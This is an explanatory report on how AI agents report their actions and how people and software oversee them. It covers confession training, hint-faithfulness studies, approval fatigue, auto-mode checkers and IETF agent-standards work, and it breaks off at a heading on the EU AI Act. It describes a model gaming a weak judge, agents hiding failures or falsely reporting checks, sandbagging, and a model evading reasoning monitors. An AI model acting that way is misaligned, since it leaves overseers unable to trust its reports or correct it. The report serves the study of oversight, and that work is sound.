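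Agents sometimes report failure honestly when given an impossible task. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model attempted programming tasks whose tests it could not honestly pass, while separate software kept a record that the model couldn't edit. The model hid no failures in 36 runs, though with so few runs the true rate of hiding them could be as high as about 8%. When the instructions included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, in 4 of 12 runs it marked the task as done and disclosed the problem only in the accompanying text, so a supervisor who looked only at the status field would have missed it.

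### Does stated reasoning show what drove an answer?

The reason an agent reports for an action is harder to check than a claim about a file. Researchers study a simpler version of this problem by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint.

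*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues, who designed the hints, had found lower rates in 2025, with 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 54% of the hints that tested their tendency to agree with people, a weakness that matters in an agent that works for a manager.

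Young also compared the models' reasoning with their final answers. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers may also omit the hint because they are short. An action report is written for a reader, so it resembles the answer more than the reasoning, and the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often reports would acknowledge such a hint.

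These percentages are approximate. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases produced overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. Multiple-choice questions also differ from long tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research that found reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. At other times, a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models trained to reason are more faithful than others but far from perfect. An agent may need its written reasoning to plan a complicated database migration, but not to write a familiar deletion command.

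### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failures. After answering, the model receives a message requesting a second output, called a *confession*. In it, the model lists the instructions and limits its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

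OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking with separate rewards for its main answer and for a confession. The reward for the answer covered qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, as judged by another model, and did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test and admitted it could therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added the confession step 25% of the time.

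*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding a model for honest confessions can work even if the judge can sometimes be fooled. In its example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If the model is then asked to confess and falsely denies cheating, it might again fool the judge half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and the judge can easily check this. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing has a higher expected reward than lying.

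OpenAI tested the idea by training a model to write sentences with exact numbers of words, using a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, which often fooled the judge. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its misbehaviour.

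Almost all the misses came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The file-server agent's mistake about dates also came from confusion, so confession training might not have exposed it. On a test of whether a model deliberately underperforms, the method also did worse after training than before. In most of the misses on that test, the model admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had given them to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

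It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a later training run. In cases where the model had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often said it had failed an objective rather than that it was unsure. A model that checks its work more thoroughly would improve in the same way. Such an improvement would still help a reviewer, but it wouldn't show that the model had stopped concealing things.

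An informal replication with a much smaller model also found that confessions became more honest with training. They stayed honest when the instructions pressured the model to look compliant, but not when the instructions were to claim full compliance regardless of the truth.

Related work suggests that honest reporting can carry over to new situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, and the models also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives when questioned.

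The most serious criticism concerns future models. The LessWrong comment *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that honesty is probably the easiest option for models today but doubts that this will last. To verify a model's claim that nothing is wrong, the judge may have to check the whole task. Honesty would then be no easier than lying for a model capable enough to predict which false denials will succeed.

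### Could approval encourage false reports?

OpenAI's method protects the reward for the main answer from anything in the confession. An approval system does the opposite, because what the agent reports can stop it from acting. This leads to an argument that approval could teach agents to write misleading reports, even though nobody wants them to. It has four premises:

1. The report affects whether a person or a program approves the action.
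2. Training rewards the agent for finishing its task, and it can't finish without approval.
3. An inaccurate report sometimes wins approval when an accurate one would not.
4. The agent's training includes the approval step, so it reinforces reports that win approval.

If all four are true, training favours reports that win approval, whether or not they are accurate.

The designer largely decides how much an agent's report affects approval. One of Sato's sample policies relies on the report, letting an agent close a booking if its stated confidence is at least 0.8, a figure that nobody verifies. The report has no effect on approval if the runtime uses only facts it has determined itself, such as the number of folders and whether a tested copy exists.

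Some evidence suggests that training rewards apparent success. Yang and colleagues point out that rewards may favour work that looks finished because honest reporting is harder to measure. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, can make them more sensitive to graders' apparent preferences. But a reward for finishing can also encourage good work. If the administrator refuses the deletion because nobody has checked the backup dates, the agent can check them and ask again. The risk is that the agent will claim to have checked them without doing so, since that takes much less work.

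Whether a false report wins approval depends on who reads it. Yang and colleagues describe a model that learned to predict what tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite a test in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. A judge may therefore reject reassurance on its own but still give a higher score when it accompanies real work.

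The premise about training is the weakest one for a company that uses somebody else's model, because the company's approvals don't change the model. Milder selection could still occur if managers prefer whichever agent gets the fewest refusals, or if the developer trains later models on customers' records.

None of these studies trained an agent whose approvals depended on its own reports, so the conclusion is still a prediction. It is plausible enough to guard against, and there are three main ways to do so.

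*Developers can reward the report separately from the task.* This works for confessions because an admission doesn't reduce the model's reward for the main task. It would work less well for approval requests, because an agent that admits a doubt may not get to finish the task and earn the reward for it. Developers would have to reward justified requests for help or let the agent finish the task another way.

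*Developers can check some reports against the log.* Suppose a false report earns one point if nobody catches it, and an honest one earns nothing. If the developer checks 5% of reports, the penalty for a false one has to exceed 19 points for honesty to score better on average (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). If the developer checks half, the penalty only has to exceed one point. Automated checks may make it practical to check more reports. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the log. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to accurate and inaccurate reports, about 13 percentage points more than the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. They labelled the reports themselves, so an independent test would be valuable.

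One reply is to base approval on derived fields, which the runtime works out itself. If the runtime counts the folders, an agent gains nothing by misreporting the number. This is the strongest of the three replies, but it covers only what the runtime can work out.

### Which entries someone can check

Every item in an action report combines entries that someone can check with entries that nobody can.

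| Item | The runtime can check before the action | Only the outcome can show | Remains the agent's declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Whether the task matches the manager's message | Whether the deletion achieved what the manager wanted | Why the agent chose this command |
| Phase | Whether earlier calls changed anything, and how often the agent has repeated itself | Whether the investigation was thorough enough | Whether the agent is planning when it calls no tools |
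| Constraints | Permissions, spending, deadlines and protected folders | Whether the action broke a limit that nobody had turned into a rule | Whether the agent considered an instruction when it chose the action |
| Confidence | How often similar statements have been true | Whether this statement was true | Whether the figure reflects the agent's actual uncertainty |
| Harm scope | How many folders the command affects, who owns them, and whether a copy can be restored | Whether anyone needed a deleted folder | What the agent expects the loss to mean for the company |

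A single outcome is weak evidence about a confidence figure, because even a well-calibrated agent is sometimes wrong. Some outcomes also come too late or never come. The finance department, for example, might not look for its June backup for a year. For an irreversible action, a reviewer should therefore try to move entries into the first column, for example by having the runtime compare the 412 folders with the backup program's records before the agent acts.

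### A matching action does not confirm the reason

In Sato's draft, the runtime compares only the names of the declared and actual actions. Sato argues that this still makes an agent accountable, because an agent that acts against its declared intent leaves a visible inconsistency. That is true only if the agent's *action* differs from what it declared. Three agents could all declare and carry out "delete backups" for different reasons:

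- The first wants to free space, as the manager asked.
- The second has misread a message and believes the company no longer needs the records.
- The third is following a hidden instruction in a supplier's document.

All three could enter "to free space, as the manager asked" as their reason and pass the comparison. A match is equally likely whether the reason is true or false, so an auditor who thought beforehand that the stated reason had an 80% chance of being true should still think so after the match.

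To test an agent's stated reason, someone has to find a situation in which a true reason and a false one would lead to different actions. *Position* (2026) describes such a test for models' reasoning, in which the researcher changes the factor that the model called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the file-server agent says it left out a folder because the folder belongs to the legal department. An engineer could copy the directory list, assign the folder to another department in the copy, and ask the agent for a new command without running it. If the agent still leaves the folder out, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

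The test needs several runs, because a model can give different answers to the same question. It is too slow to run for every approval, but a company could use it on a sample of past actions to learn whether an agent's reasons are usually informative. Passing the test doesn't prove that the agent will give its true reasons in other situations.

### Reading the reasoning text instead

A reviewer who doubts an agent's reports might prefer to read the model's reasoning, or have another program monitor it. As Barak and colleagues explain, the model writes its reasoning because doing so helps with the task, whereas a confession or a report is an answer to somebody's question. The reasoning can therefore reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The file-server agent might write "these dates could be copied from the originals, but the command is simpler this way", even though the report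 has no field for copied dates.

In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave monitoring programs a model's reasoning, its confession or both. In many tests, a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the reasoning, but in some cases confessions helped. Many of these tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model, which isn't what confessions are for.

Developers can't count on reasoning text remaining informative, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it avoided detection by OpenAI's monitors. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

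These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than its usual behavior. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and it found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. Still, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on the models' reasoning.

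The trend may continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would adopt and extend the technique until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Confessions might still work in that case, because OpenAI found that they worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer.

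For now, a company can collect an agent's reasoning and its report and compare them. If the file-server agent mentions copied dates in its reasoning but lists no doubts in its report, the runtime should hold the deletion until someone has investigated the difference. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the same model wrote both.

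## When should an agent carry on, and when should it wait for a person?

An agent should ask a person when the answer is likely to prevent enough loss to justify the interruption. That depends on how often the person catches mistakes, and people who answer dozens of routine requests seem to catch very few. It is usually better to agree on limits beforehand, let software check ordinary actions, and reserve human review for actions that could do serious damage and can't be undone.

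### A rule for asking

Let *p* be the chance that an action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and *c* the cost of asking, including the delay. If the agent carries on, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c, and a wrong action still gets past the reviewer with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + (1 − d)(1 − p)L. Asking is cheaper when:

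d(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the action has a 95% chance of being right, the reviewer catches 30% of errors, and asking the reviewer costs 15 dollars. If a mistake would cost 20,000 dollars, asking saves 0.3 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 300 dollars on average, so the agent should ask. If a mistake would cost 100 dollars, asking saves 1.50 dollars on average, so the agent should carry on. Asking breaks even when a mistake would cost 1,000 dollars.

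Instead of asking, an agent can also make a mistake less costly. The file-server deletion has at most a 75% chance of being right, so if a mistake would cost 20,000 dollars, asking is worth at least 1,500 dollars. If the agent moves the folders to a holding area instead, a mistake might cost only 100 dollars' worth of somebody's time. With a 75% chance of being right, asking would then save about 7.50 dollars, and the agent could go ahead.

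### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If an agent reports a 95% chance of success but similar actions have succeeded only 70% of the time, it should start asking when the possible loss reaches about $167, rather than $1,000. This is another reason to prefer past results to the agent's stated confidence.

The loss also has to include harm to other people. The IT manager may lose nothing if the finance department's records disappear, so a rule that counts only the manager's losses would let the agent carry on. Adding finance's loss to L helps, but it doesn't give the manager the right to take that risk on finance's behalf. Some actions need permission from a particular person, whatever the expected loss.

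A reviewer can also refuse an action that was right. If the reviewer refuses right actions with probability *f*, and each refusal wastes *G* dollars, asking is worthwhile only when d(1 − p)L > c + fpG. With a possible loss of 2,000 dollars, the agent should ask under the original rule, because 30 is more than 15. But if the reviewer refuses 5% of right actions and each refusal wastes 400 dollars, the right-hand side rises to 34, which is more than 30, so the agent should carry on.

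The rule also treats each action separately. Suppose an agent is about to make 1,000 similar changes, each of which could lose 100 dollars. Under the rule, the agent wouldn't ask about any single change. But if one false assumption would spoil all 1,000, the possible loss is 100,000 dollars, and asking one question about the assumption would save 1,500 dollars on average.

### Frequent requests and careless approvals

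A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends partly on how often the agent asks for approval. Frequent requests can cause what engineers call *approval fatigue*. Someone who has just approved forty harmless commands expects that the next one will probably be harmless too, so they have little reason to read it closely.

Most of the field data come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026, they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reviewed plans more closely and rejected 39% of them.

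Many people also stop answering permission requests. The August post reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

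These experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, but they may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50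 or more requests.

The table puts these figures into the asking rule, again with p = 0.95 and a cost of 15 dollars per question.

| Reviewer | Chance of catching the error | Smallest loss worth a question |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | $1,000 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | About $1,760 |
| All testers | 13.6% | About $2,200 |
| Testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | $6,000 |

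Suppose an agent asks about all 60 actions in a session, and the last would cause a loss of 20,000 dollars. A reviewer with a 5% chance of catching it saves 1,000 dollars on average, before subtracting the cost of answering the other 59 questions. If the agent asks about only the five riskiest actions, the harmful one is among them, and the reviewer has a 17% chance of catching it, the average saving is 3,400 dollars. The harm from an unnecessary question therefore includes the errors it causes the reviewer to miss later.

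The testers probably did worse than careful professionals would, because they were working on a test project and had nothing of their own to lose. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been people who click quickly, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. And the company that ran the study was about to make an alternative to these requests its default setting. Even so, Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe.

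### Letting software answer most of the requests

The alternative is *auto mode*, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the study, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the number blocked to 943.

Auto mode sends only some actions to the checker. It allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and edits inside the project, which a programmer can review later. The checker screens all other actions quickly, then examines only the suspicious-looking ones more slowly and carefully.

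The checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something, for instance by claiming that the user has already agreed. In tests, the checker was worse at spotting actions that went beyond the user's wishes when it could also read the agent's text and tool results.

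In Anthropic's earlier tests, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

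Such a checker could also miss the problem with the file-server command, because the manager did ask for deletions. The backup program's records would reveal it, but the checker isn't given the results of the agent's tools. Anthropic has since started giving the checker some derived facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code, it now receives a list of what has changed.

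When the checker blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm does little harm. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. Anthropic announced on 22 October that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps for individuals and small teams, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

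### What developers ask of their agents

Developers also publish rules for how an agent should behave when nobody is checking it. OpenAI's are in its *Model Spec*, a public description of how it wants its models to act. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) says a model can reduce the impact of its errors by controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty, and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

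OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the guidance on side effects as a list of considerations that the model has to weigh against finishing the task quickly and well, not as a mechanical rule. OpenAI also says the Model Spec is partly a target, so it doesn't prove that current models behave this way.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and auto mode adds more than twenty rules about what to block. The table compares these with the Model Spec.

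| Matter | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Keep actions in proportion to the goal and avoid bad surprises | Block actions that affect other people's work or send data to places the user hasn't named |
| Destructive steps | Keep irreversible actions to a minimum | Block irreversible losses, such as mass deletion of stored files, unless the user has clearly authorised them |
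| Pausing | Express uncertainty and give users what they need to decide | Let the agent look for a safer way, then pass repeated blocks to a person |
| Reversible choices | Prefer approaches that somebody can undo | Allow edits inside a project without a check, because a programmer can review them later |

The Model Spec and auto mode mostly agree about what is dangerous, but the Model Spec relies on the agent's own judgement when it acts. In auto mode, a separate program applies the rules, so they still have an effect when the agent's judgement fails. Anything the agent decides for itself in auto mode also counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" doesn't permit it to delete a batch of branches it chose itself.

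An agent that follows the Model Spec should prefer the holding area to permanent deletion. But it might not stop to ask about the dates, because an agent can express uncertainty only about a problem it has noticed.

Agents often stop without being told to. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before an action, while 35% were to offer a choice of approaches. The study doesn't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

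### When can the agent decide for itself?

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) examines when it is safe to let an agent choose whether to ask. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the person either trusts it or oversees it. The person can correct an action only if they have chosen to oversee and the agent asks, so they cannot stop an agent that chooses to act.

Their main result is that, under two conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, its doing so can't leave the person worse off.

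The game has to be a *potential game*, which means that the players have a shared score, and whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, the shared score changes by exactly as much as that player's own score. The person's score is then the shared score plus a remainder that depends only on what the agent does. If the agent gains by acting without asking, the shared score also rises.

The other condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the person's remainder doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, which means the person gets no private benefit from questions. This condition would fail for a trainee who learns from every question, because the agent could save effort by not asking while the trainee lost a lesson.

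The simplest way to meet both conditions is to reward the agent and the person identically:

reward = −(penalty if the action is unsafe) − (cost if the agent asks) − (cost if the person oversees)

These are similar to L and c in the asking rule. Somebody still has to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation, which is most of the work for a file server.

Overman and Bayati also show that if each player's reward stays within κ of a common reward at every step, the person loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting. Here γ is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step into the future. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, this limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in one of their experiments was 50, so even small differences in rewards leave a fairly weak guarantee. If an agent's training rewards it mainly for finishing tasks, its rewards could differ from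 its principal's by much more.

In that experiment, an agent learned an efficient route through a simple grid, and the researchers then placed lava across the route. The agent and its overseer learned to avoid the lava completely, intervening at about 28% of steps.

A more realistic experiment used 144 office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones on tasks it hadn't seen. But another language model played the person. It chose to oversee at 99.8% of risky points and wasn't subject to fatigue. Its oversight also prevented every violation, which amounts to setting d at 1, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn when to ask, but it doesn't show that a person's answer would keep the agent's actions safe.

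### Intervening before an irreversible action

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much good and harm an AI supervisor does by stepping in. Small AI agents did the back-office work of a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers and correcting stock records. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it go ahead or replace it, but could replace only one action per run.

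The researchers then restored the simulation to the moment before the action and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from its original one. They measured the effect of the intervention as the difference between the two success rates, which accounts for the agent's chance of recovering unaided. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score subtracts 5 percentage points for every interruption.

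| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | Interventions in successful runs | Net score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

Unnecessary interventions did almost no damage, partly because the supervisor replaced an action instead of stopping the run, and the agent usually went on to finish the task. A person who refuses a payment on the day it is due could do more harm.

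The net scores also depend on how often agents fail, and a supervisor for agents that rarely fail needs to raise few false alarms. In this test, 71% of the runs were heading for failure, because the researchers had selected tasks on which the agents failed repeatedly. If only 1% were, the points Gemini gained would roughly equal the points it lost by interrupting, and GPT-6 Luna would lose more than a point per run on average.

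Models that were good at explaining failures weren't always good at preventing them. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a complete run and knew it had failed, its corrections raised the success rate by 45.2 points, but as a live supervisor it raised the rate by only 30.6 points. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, did about as well as the best supervisor, so checking every irreversible action may not require an expensive model.

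An average run contained 17 irreversible actions. If agents had to ask before each one, a person supervising three runs would have to answer about 50 requests. By roughly that point, Anthropic's testers were catching one dangerous command in twenty. Asking before every irreversible action can therefore mean too many questions in some jobs, but it would mean very few in others. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible, though Claude classified the calls and couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones.

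### Setting limits in advance and reviewing a sample afterwards

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should do much of their overseeing before the agent starts. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she looks only at monthly totals, she won't notice that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished work.

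They propose that she write a *normative agenda* of rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision to her. The agent works within this agenda, and she intervenes during the work only under conditions she chose beforehand. Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did and why, and revises the agenda.

The agenda should include the purposes behind the rules, because an agent can respond well to each immediate reason and still miss the larger purpose. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly but hurry a passenger who wanted to get home safely rather than quickly. A human assistant learns such priorities from colleagues and conversation, but a manager can't rely on an agent to do so. For the file server, the manager could write "we keep backups so that every department can recover its records", which would give the agent a reason to question a deletion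 that its other rules allow.

Baum and colleagues list failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. On the file server, the manager might forget to protect finance's records, the agent might turn "older than 90 days" into a test of modification dates or ignore the rule about the legal folder, or the auditor might check only whether the command succeeded. They also argue that the principal must answer for the outcome even when not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test whether people can write good agendas.

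Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests using triggers and closer monitoring mainly when the stakes are high, when an action is hard to undo, and when the agent has more freedom, for example to choose its own tools or remember earlier sessions. An automatic monitor would then stop the agent or call a person. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly adjusted monitor can send people too many alerts, which would bring back approval fatigue.

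Reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who examines 1% of the actions has an 18% chance of seeing any of the 20, and would need to examine about 14% for a 95% chance. It makes sense to sample more heavily from actions that came close to a limit or that the agent was unsure about.

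Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company profits when its agents are interrupted less, but its testers' results support the argument. Those results don't support removing people from rare, serious decisions, where reviewers get fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

### What each arrangement needs from the report

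| Arrangement | Parts of the action report it needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | The task as given, what will change, the harm scope and the agent's main doubts, in a few lines | Errors in the middle of many routine requests |
| A program checks each action | The task as given, the full command, the limits and facts from the runtime, but not the agent's reasons | Actions that the user's vague words seem to permit |
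| Limits and triggers fixed in advance | Distance to each limit, running totals, phase, reversibility and past success rates, in fields a program can read | Situations that nobody foresaw |
| A person reviews a sample afterwards | The complete record, including the agent's interpretation, reasons and evidence as they stood at the time | Rare errors, and damage that is already permanent |

A company can combine all four. On the file server, the manager could remove the agent's access to the legal department's folder and ban permanent deletion. If the backup program's records confirm a folder's age and the folder doesn't belong to finance, the agent could move it to the holding area without asking. The agent could then handle up to 374 folders alone, and it should ask the head of finance one question about finance's 38. Each department could try to find a few of its older records during the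 30 days before anyone empties the holding area, and the final deletion would need a person's approval.

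## How far have standards bodies and lawmakers got?

Standards bodies and lawmakers have made more progress on identifying agents and who authorised them than on what agents should tell people about each action. The IETF turned down a session on agent auditing in July 2026. Later that month, participants in another session supported a group on agent communication but rejected its proposed scope. EU law will require logs and human oversight for some agents from December 2027, but it does not require a field for an agent's goal or confidence.

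### Two proposals at the IETF

The IETF does most of its work in working groups, each with a charter that sets its scope. People who want a new group usually ask first for a *BoF* ("birds of a feather") session, an open meeting to find out whether enough people agree on the problem. If it goes well, they revise the proposed charter, and the IETF's steering group votes on it.

In May 2026, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Pam Dingle of Microsoft and Henk Birkholz proposed a session on agent auditing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) argued that logs, tracing systems and authorisation tools each capture part of what happened, but companies have no common way to connect a user's intent with the delegations, permissions and actions that follow in other organisations. The proposed group would have defined a shared data model for records and a way to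 pass audit information along with web requests.

On 6 July, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session, and the request's public history gives no reason. The IETF had already approved the request in *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) on 11 June, so it may have thought one session on agents' communications was enough, but this is a guess. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their draft in September.

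The approved session, agentproto, took place in Vienna on 23 July, and the IETF's attendance list has 368 names. The proposers wanted a protocol that keeps track of a long exchange among several agents, including text, voice and large files. A user planning a business trip could then say "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation would reach the right agents. They also wanted a framework document to show how this protocol fits with others for identity, permissions and finding agents.

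The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give these results for the shows of hands.

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
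| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

These results are not binding. A co-chair compiled the draft minutes with an AI agent from human notes, the chat and the slides, so participants may still correct some details.

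Only 38 people considered the charter's scope correct, though 154 supported forming a group with that charter. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proposers, pointed out that "correct" doesn't mean "complete", so some people may have voted no because something was missing. Others wanted the group to do less, including Stephen Farrell, who suggested dropping the framework. Altanai Bisht objected that the charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour and asked for signals that would help applications detect misuse.

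The last row may matter most to companies that hope to use the result. Only 110 people answered the question, and only 42 of them said they would implement the protocols.

### Has the IETF formed a group?

The IETF vote on the agentproto group did not charter it, although *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reported that the group "was chartered with strong consensus". The same article says that the charter still needs rewriting before the steering group can review it. On 1 September, the IETF (2026) described the agentproto session as a test of support for a charter and said that discussion was continuing on a mailing list.

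A related proposal shows how much work can remain after a session. DAWN, a proposed group on how agents find each other, also met in Vienna. By the end of August, the steering group was voting on whether DAWN's charter was ready for outside comment. According to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), the charter had enough support to pass, but one steering group member, Roman Danyliw, had blocked it. He asked, among other things, whether DAWN could ignore security, since the charter only required it to "consider" keeping information confidential and intact.

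The IETF scheduled its next meeting for 14–20 November in San Francisco, but a charter can also advance between meetings, as DAWN's did. The group's official IETF page, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, shows whether a charter exists.

Even if the agentproto group succeeds, it might do little to standardise action reports. In the IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026), an organiser of an earlier meeting on the subject gives a personal view that communication between people and agents needs little standardisation, because it is often specific to one agent. The organiser sees more need for standards where one company's agent deals with another company's agent or tools. The IETF is therefore more likely to standardise records that pass between companies than the screens on which people approve an agent's actions.

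One exchange in Vienna did touch on goals. Dick Hardt described a system in which many interactions share a "mission", meaning the goal they pursue. Ted Hardie replied that showing a request belongs to a mission is different from authorising an action, and that the two should stay separate. On the file server, a deletion could be part of freeing space even if nobody had authorised it.

Naveed Ihsanullah raised a problem that affects any audit record. An investigator may need to know who was responsible for an agent months after its credentials have expired and its sessions have ended. He asked whether the group would standardise a lasting owner for each agent or assume that somebody else would. A record that identifies only an expired credential would be of limited use to the finance department when it finds a backup missing.

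### Which agents does the EU AI Act cover?

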